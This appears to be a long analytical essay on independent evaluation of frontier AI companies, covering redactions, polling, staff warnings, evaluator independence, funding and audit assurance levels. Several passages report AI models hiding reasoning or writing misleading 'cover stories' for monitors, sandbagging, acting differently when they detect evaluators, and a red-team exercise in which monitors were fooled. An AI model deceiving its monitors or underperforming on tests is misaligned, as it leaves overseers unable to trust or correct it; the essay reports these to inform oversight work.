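A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and it could leak through an evaluator without being published. Reuters reported that AI companies worry evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it needs barriers between its teams even if everyone behaves honestly.

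Other information is dangerous if the wrong people get it. A report that explained exactly how to get past a filter on biological weapons would help anyone who wanted to build such a weapon. Details that speed up AI research could also help careless developers. Anthropic gave this reason for some of its redactions in November. A company could make this last argument about almost any useful information, so it needs more scrutiny than the others.

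These reasons all concern what readers could do with the information, whereas a company that wants to avoid embarrassment worries about what readers will think of the company. Suppose an evaluator finds that a filter failed for four months. The filter's design may be a trade secret, and the wording that gets past it may be dangerous. The length of the failure is neither, but disclosing it would damage the company's reputation. If the company redacts the design and the wording but discloses the four-month failure, readers have some reason to believe its explanation for the redactions.

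The company should also apply the same rule to good news. If it has published figures on its models' rate of improvement that impressed investors, it cannot easily claim that similar figures alarming to the public are secret.

Lawsuits give companies another reason for secrecy. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the four assessors, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An evaluator's report on weak safeguards could become evidence in a case like this, which would give OpenAI a reason to limit the report even if publishing it would not help rivals or endanger anyone.

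An evaluator who saw the original can often judge whether a company had a good reason to redact a figure that is both commercially valuable and embarrassing. Anthropic's terms allow METR to say that a redaction was unjustified. Apollo and Transluce have an explicit right to comment on OpenAI's redactions, but it covers only how the redactions affected their conclusions.

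## What the public, specialists and employees say

Most people will never read an evaluator's report or know whether a company had a good reason to redact it, so they have to decide whether to take the company's word. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. The poll interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026.

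Surveys can show whether people believe the companies' assurances, but not whether external evaluation makes AI safer. The researchers in Gujarat could answer that kind of question because they measured the factories' pollution rather than asking local residents whether they trusted the auditors.

Distrust of AI executives may also have little to do with catastrophic risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026, found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways too. An honest report on catastrophic risk would not change what they expect to happen to jobs.

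### Who the public wants to check AI

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety before release, allowing more than one answer. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

Americans were more favorable to the industry when asked who should write the rules. Only 16% wanted each company to write its own, but 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, almost the same as the 54% who wanted the government to write the rules.

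More recent polls also show public support for outside checks. Roughly three in four Californians said in the spring of 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In June the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults. Its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". It also reports that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

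It is less clear that Americans want the government to do the checking. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes private evaluators, surveyed 2,036 people in August and September 2025 and found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. But when the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between standards led by the government and standards led by companies, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies. The company-led option had "the companies themselves evaluating whether they are meeting those standards" (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

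These results are compatible, because someone can expect the government to do a poor job and still not want companies to assess their own work. Only the second question mentioned self-assessment. Each organisation's result also suits the policy it favours, so Gallup's finding of a similar preference for independent experts is useful corroboration.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of the respondents, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

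The European Commission's Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people in spring 2024 focused on AI at work, which 84% wanted carefully managed to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This shows support for rules but gives little evidence of who people think should test frontier models. Both European surveys also came before the AI break-ins of 2026.

### How the wording changes the answer

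The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reported overwhelming support in 2026 for White House safety procedures for AI. The AI Policy Institute asked about a similar idea, a formal safety review before release, but told people that opponents feared red tape, slower innovation and too much official control over products. Respondents still supported the review by 65% to 19%, or about 3.4 to 1. The two polls had different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

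The AI Policy Institute's other questions also named objections:

| Proposal | Objection in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law making companies run safety tests before release | Slower innovation; too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape; slower innovation; official control over products | 65% | 19% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | Government influence over companies; slower American development | 59% | 23% |
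| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence; China carries on without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

Support was lowest for the proposal paired with an objection that mentioned China, but the policy varied along with the objection, so the mention of China may not be the reason. The most popular proposal would legally require companies to test their own models, so majority support for "mandatory testing" does not always mean majority support for outside evaluators.

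The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) emphasised that oversight won under all eight question framings, which is a fair reading of the results. But its strongest result, 78% to 8%, came from a question whose only alternative was no regulation, a position few companies openly defend.

Mentioning slower development seems to make little difference to public support for AI safety rules. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

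However, many people don't see delay as a drawback. An AP-NORC poll, reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article "Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds" (2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. For most of the public, the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes a second benefit. A harder question would name a loss people care about, such as a medical treatment arriving two years later.

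Quinnipiac found that 69% of respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, and 81% wanted safety to come before innovation. But Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that it was unclear how people ranked safety against competition with China. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This gives some indication of their priorities, but they rated each goal separately and never had to choose between them.

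A pollster could test this by randomly splitting 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. Both groups would get the same question about mandatory outside evaluation, but one version would add "even if a Chinese company releases a similar model first". A gap of more than about four points would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the added words would probably explain it.

People also give opinions on questions they know little about. Every answer recorded for Verasight's question on independent review expressed some degree of support or opposition. The same survey asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. This question let them decline to judge, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. Of the rest, about twice as many chose the government as chose Anthropic. That month, 68% of the 3,152 adults in a Gallup survey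 called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI.

One remedy is to brief people before asking their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland did this with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public was wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". Briefed opinions are better evidence of what people would want if they had thought about the issue, but most of the voters politicians have to deal with haven't been briefed.

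### What specialists recommend

Specialists know more than the public about what an outside check involves. In the spring of 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Fifty-one replied, and 98% of them agreed that the leading developers should have third parties audit powerful models before deploying them.

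Of the 92 experts invited, 41 did not reply, but even if all of them had disagreed, 50 experts, or 54% of those invited, would still have been in favour. A bigger limitation is that Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, so the result describes a selected group of people who already worked on these questions. Under the statement's wording, developers would also commission the audits, so the experts' near-unanimity does not show that they agree on who should choose and pay the auditor, which the Gujarat trial suggests is crucial.

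For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts to assess 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. More than 60% of the experts rated three measures as effective in all four areas of risk: third-party audits before deployment, sharing reports of safety incidents, and assessing risks before deployment, which a developer can do for itself. These specialists seem to have seen outside audits as adding to a company's own work rather than replacing it.

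These answers are informed predictions, because few people in 2023 and 2024 had seen an outside audit of a frontier developer. The experts were mostly reasoning from other industries and from their knowledge of the technology, and some stood to get work from mandatory audits. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have since signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

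Evaluators' accounts of their own work may be more useful than their recommendations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The quote is second-hand, and Bauer-Kahan wrote legislation on AI auditors, so she may not be neutral. But METR depends on access in the same way, and researchers could survey evaluators about how often they have softened a finding to keep their access.

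### Employees who asked for a right to warn

Employees can know about a problem before any evaluator does. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government that described significant safety concerns among staff at leading AI companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously.

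The signatories argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about risks and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

The letter asked companies to make four promises:

- They would not use contracts to stop staff criticising them over risks.
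- They would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support open criticism, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

Weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms. It responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline, but with a company hotline, the company still decides what to do about a report.

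Congress has since considered the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect staff who report safety risks to the government even if no law has been broken. It would also override some confidentiality agreements. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 69% supported the bill and 14% opposed it, after reading that it might let employees leak proprietary information.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

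In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). According to Fortune, another Anthropic researcher, Sam Marks, said that more senior staff are more worried, and that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

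Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That he gave up those shares to make his warning is good evidence that he meant it, but it is not evidence that he was right about the risk. He also said he was worried about what Anthropic would do under pressure but had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his account of its conduct up to then favours the company.

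*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a broader report that followed on November 24, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees felt executives did not appreciate how severe the risks were.

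OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed that many staff were worried.

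### Testimony and samples

Mills's sources can report what they saw, but they are not a random sample of staff. The two companies employ thousands of people, so two dozen sources could have come forward whether 2% of the staff were worried or 80%. The phrase "many employees" reflects the sources' impression of their colleagues. Worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist, and journalists have more reason to write about them. But staff who own shares may prefer to stay quiet, and the dismissals at OpenAI could have discouraged others from speaking.

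A witness can still reveal a fact that a survey would miss. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Whether this happened does not depend on what share of the staff agrees. Someone with access to the models' records, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to check.

To learn how common the worries are, an outside body would have to survey staff anonymously and publish the response rate. Boeing's survey of employees who acted for the aviation regulator shows that staff will report pressure when asked. The most useful questions would be about things staff have seen, such as whether anyone skipped a safety test in the past year to meet a release date. If 1,000 people got that question, half replied, and 30% of those said yes, the true share could be anywhere from 15%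 to 65%, depending on how the others would have answered. Even the lowest figure would mean 150 employees whose accounts an evaluator could follow up.

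## What an independent evaluation needs

An evaluator following up those employees' accounts would have to question staff, read and understand internal records, and publish the findings. The evaluator would also need the freedom to pursue awkward questions, no financial or personal reason to drop them, and some assurance that a bad finding would have consequences. Lacking even one of these can spoil an evaluation.

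Evaluators have asked for most of this themselves. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to let outsiders in, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out terms for working inside a developer. The forum is an association of evaluation groups. Its open letter had more than 100 signatures at publication, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Jefferson Public Radio later put the number above 200. The letter has five conditions:

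- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company lets in several organisations with different expertise and allows them to report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process.
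- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo does not meet the last condition, because Apollo needs approval for the people it talks to. Some signatories run organisations that would get more work if companies accepted the letter, though its terms would restrict them too. The letter also leaves a large gap, since a developer could choose its own evaluator, pay a flat fee and still meet every condition.

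*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an earlier and longer plan published in January, proposed audits of whole companies, with four levels of confidence in the result. Several contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

### Independence in money and careers

An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften bad news, even if the fee for this one is fixed. Brundage and colleagues would bar audit firms from relying on any single client for much of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An evaluator with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to get below 15%. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator could meet these limits only by also doing other work or by getting its funding from sources other than the developers.

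METR receives donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Apollo, by contrast, asks the companies it evaluates to pay market rates. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and removes staff from any evaluation in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but Apollo still has to worry about whether the companies will hire it again.

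Career and personal ties are harder to avoid. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* noted that METR employs former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, one of whom had just left Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some AI company employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

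In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the connections of the forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to work for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies had this relationship with their environmental inspectors. METR's own policy has a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

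An evaluator's funding and friendships do not show which way it is biased. Much of the money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could cause human extinction. Those donors might welcome alarming results, while friends at Anthropic might hope for reassuring ones. METR has published findings that Anthropic disliked, or at least had to answer, and those findings are better evidence about its bias than its personal connections are.

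A complete ban on ties to developers would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no shares in the company and that people wait for a set period before moving between developers and auditors. If that leaves too few experts, recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead. These measures would deal with most of the financial conflicts but wouldn't do much about friendships in a small field, so a second team from outside that circle would help.

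### Ways to pay

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It can pay immediately | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| All developers, through a levy | The company doesn't pick its evaluator | Developers may gain influence over the fund |
| Government | Evaluators do not need developers' money | Political pressure and difficulty hiring experts |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They lose only up to the limit of the policy |
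| Donors | Evaluators can refuse company money | Donations are unpredictable and donors have their own interests |

The Gujarat trial supports paying evaluators from a central fund, provided the fund also chooses them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different company after a set period.

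Even $10 million is more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated for the most intensive audits of a company. But it is far less than Anthropic plans to spend on its partnership with Accenture, which averages about $200 million a year. If most evaluators relied on deals like that one for their income, a small independent fund might not change their incentives much.

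Insurers have a reason to check safety claims, because they may have to pay if they accept a false one. That reason is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses are limited, as the developer's are. An insurer that has sold $500 million of cover loses $500 million whether the accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to find out which is more likely. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argued that insurers can't price catastrophic AI risk until they have an outside assessment they trust. Insurers would probably be more useful once such assessments exist, and for smaller accidents.

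Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from company payment, but did not choose between the alternatives because they lacked evidence. Donations are a reasonable stopgap. A levy would be better in the long run if developers could not control the fund or leave it when they disliked a report.

### Skill

Hiring constrains METR more than money does. It secured commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, according to Business Standard, but struggled to hire researchers even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000. It had around 35 employees at the time.

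The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Apollo had 15 to 20 people, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

An evaluator without the right skills can miss a problem even with access to every document. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). No existing evaluator could do that alone at a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in biology or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole report.

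### Access to models, records and people

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers, much as a customer can. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that evaluators need much more access than this.

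White-box access lets the evaluator study a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and train the model further. Further training can show what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing the safeguards. Gray-box access gives the evaluator only some of these internals. Casper and colleagues also wanted evaluators to see information outside the model, such as training methods, data and the results of the company's own tests.

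Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need people who can answer questions, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Some tests also have to happen inside the company, because questioning a model from outside doesn't reveal how well the company's monitors work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes made while planning the attack, as they might cover a real agent's written reasoning.

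Such access makes the evaluator a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive from most of its staff. Developers can fairly ask for precautions like these before they share a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that evaluators use company devices, work on company premises and use sealed computing environments in which neither side can copy the other's secrets.

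Evaluators need access to companies even if companies are required to publish more. A publication requirement would be simpler and would help, but some of the most important details are too dangerous to publish, and others make sense only to specialists. Readers also can't see what a company has left out, including problems the company itself hasn't noticed. Freedman and Hadfield pointed out that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins at three outside companies months after they happened, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its records. A disclosure rule would not have revealed the break-ins before that search.

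### Freedom to choose the questions

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents the industry's narrower view, recommending outside assessment "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's claims or add expertise. If the developer decides which claims need confirming, an evaluator can do honest work on the wrong question. Company-funded drug trials can favour a product in the same way without breaking any rules.

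Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole:

- The evaluator tests the public model, but staff are using a more dangerous one internally.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test.
- Each part is safe alone but not in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request may still carry it out when a program splits it into innocent-looking steps.
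- The public product is secure, but the weights are easy to steal.

They therefore want auditors to be able to set their own measures of success and widen the investigation as they learn more. METR draws a similar conclusion from its assessment of four developers in early 2026. For the risk of misaligned AI, it thinks checking a company at regular intervals is much more promising than checking each model on the day of its release.

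Evaluators should be able to question the company's risk threshold itself. Brundage and colleagues note that safety frameworks often set a very high bar for what counts as unacceptable risk. If evaluators may check only whether a model falls below that bar, they could correctly approve a model that still endangers the public.

### Publication and consequences

The right to publish stops a company from suppressing a finding, but evaluators shouldn't publish everything. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises them to withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or would spoil the test. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. The company could correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, and an arbitrator could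 settle any remaining disputes. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", which is a good reason to have somebody other than the company decide them.

A published finding still needs to have consequences for the company, as it did in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant. Some penalties don't require a new law. Government buyers could insist on an audit, insurers could charge companies more if they didn't have one, and a certificate could lapse when the company changed its model. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could count that against it, as financial auditors do.

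These penalties depend on customers and insurers caring about the same risks as the public. A business buying a coding assistant may not care much whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. Gyges made a related complaint that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

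### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much auditors have verified and how much they have taken on trust. The level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an audit could in principle reach a high level while finding that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | Still taken on trust | Forecast in January 2026 |
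|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to versions of one system; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
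| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any record, process or person | That monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

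Suppose a company says its new model is below the company's threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it at least doubles the share of novices who complete harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. In the company's trial, 20% succeeded with the internet alone and 26% with the model.

An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks asking the model private biology questions, with its safeguards on and off, and interviews a few key staff. If the model easily gives expert help that the company said it could not give, the auditor will probably notice. But the auditor has only a summary of the trial, and takes the company's word that the participants were novices, that they used the final version of the model and that 26% succeeded. The auditor can say at most that three weeks of testing found no sign of a serious problem.

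An AAL-2 auditor gets the trial's records and talks to the people who ran it. The records might show that the company tested a version from two months before release, or ran three trials and reported the most reassuring one. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, and checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats only a sample of the company's tests, so the audit is much more likely to catch frequent careless errors than a single deliberate misreport. Suppose the company ran 200 smaller tests and misreported ten. If the auditor repeats 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the ten is 66%. If the company misreported only one, the chance of including it is 10%.

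At AAL-3 the auditor can examine every model the company has. An internal research model without filters might raise the novices' success rate to 45%, above the threshold, even though the company's claim about the public model was true. The auditor can also train the public model on more biology to see what a thief might get out of it. Records of computing use should reveal any large training run the company has not mentioned. The approval lapses if the model changes significantly.

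An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat, for example by training a biology model on hidden computers or secretly removing the safeguards for one customer. Several independent teams therefore check the hardware, rely on logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control, and think countries such as the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

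No assurance level can show that the threshold was sensible. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that 26% of the novices succeeded, but it would not settle what success at harmless tasks implies about real weapons. The higher levels mostly protect against a careless or dishonest company, so better tests would still have to come from research.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. In METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed in 2026, METR had much of the access and used many of the methods that AAL-2 calls for, but the study covered one question and Anthropic held back some information. METR's access inside Anthropic is ongoing, as AAL-3 requires, but does not extend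 to the models' architecture. By December 2026, AAL-1 was clearly feasible and companies had allowed substantial parts of AAL-2, but no published arrangement came close to meeting AAL-3 as a whole.

### Weak tests and models that notice them

Better access doesn't help much if the tests are bad. NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, completed its first best-practice guide only in July 2026, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) covers existing automated tests, most of which measure what a model can do, and leaves out much of what a company audit would involve. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI summarised also noted that evaluations do not always measure risk.

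Models can also change their behaviour depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko reported on an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

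Chiodo proposed sampling a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Evaluators probably need both these samples and deliberate tests, along with access to the model's internals, which might show that it has detected a test even if its output doesn't mention it.

This objection is strongest against a reassuring result from a test of a model's behaviour, and much weaker against an audit of the company. For example, Claude's beliefs about its audience did not affect whether Anthropic's biological weapons filter ran on its contractors' chats. An evaluator could have found out by checking the system's settings.

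### Audits that become box-ticking

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. That makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, worried instead about companies volunteering for tests for show, to reassure the public. She thought strong legal requirements could prevent this.

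Certification in the chemical industry showed that an outside check can achieve very little. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping some tests secret so that companies can't train for them, and having auditors attack safeguards creatively instead of following a fixed list. They would also have auditors write down what counts as a pass before seeing the results. Someone would also have to inspect the auditors.

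This freedom makes it harder to compare companies, because two auditors may look for different things. A sensible compromise is for all auditors to run the same short list of tests, then spend most of their time on whatever looks suspicious. A developer could still prepare for the shared tests, but passing them would no longer be enough to satisfy the auditor.

### Who has to prove what

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that evaluators accept that a company may carry on until someone proves its model dangerous, whereas a company taking such a risk should have to prove the model safe first. They also argue that evaluators use talent and money that could go into campaigning for laws, and that a favorable report gives the company good publicity.

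The complaint about publicity is fair when a company can pick the evaluator and limit the report. The claim about lost campaigning is harder to judge, because evaluations can also add to the pressure for a law. A law that relies on outside evaluations will also need people who already know how to do them.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Evaluators prove that 50 of these are dangerous, wrongly clear 5, and cannot decide about 45. Of the 900 safe models, they clear 500 and cannot decide about 400.

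| Rule | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless someone proves danger | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Release only if evaluators clear the model | 505 | 5 | 400 |

The evaluators do the same work under both rules. The stricter rule prevents nine-tenths of the dangerous releases, but it also holds back almost half of the safe models. Holding back that many would be absurd for models whose worst failure is buggy code, but might be a small sacrifice for models that could help to start a pandemic. The United States adopted the stricter rule for drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

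So the critics' argument is against the rule that evaluators currently work under. Brundage and colleagues' plan could support a stricter rule, because from AAL-2 upwards the company must first make its own safety case, and the auditor then checks most or all of it. But evaluators cannot impose the stricter rule themselves. Somebody with authority over the company has to decide what happens to the 445 models that evaluators could not classify.

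## Who should set the rules: an industry body, licensed evaluators or the state

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted an outside body with the power to keep a dangerous model from the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that they agreed on independent testing before release, and on one American system instead of separate rules in every state. They disagreed about who should hold that power. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a government agency like the one that regulates aircraft. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted a body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee.

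### An industry body, with and without a supervisor

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body to test AI models, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Benchmarks would be used to decide which models count as "frontier-class", and developers would submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would test for skill at hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

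The body would first write its tests with the developers' help and might update them every quarter. Later it would build its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Independent members would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

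The weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis gave no date for it and did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough. Until testing became compulsory, a developer that expected to fail could decline to be tested.

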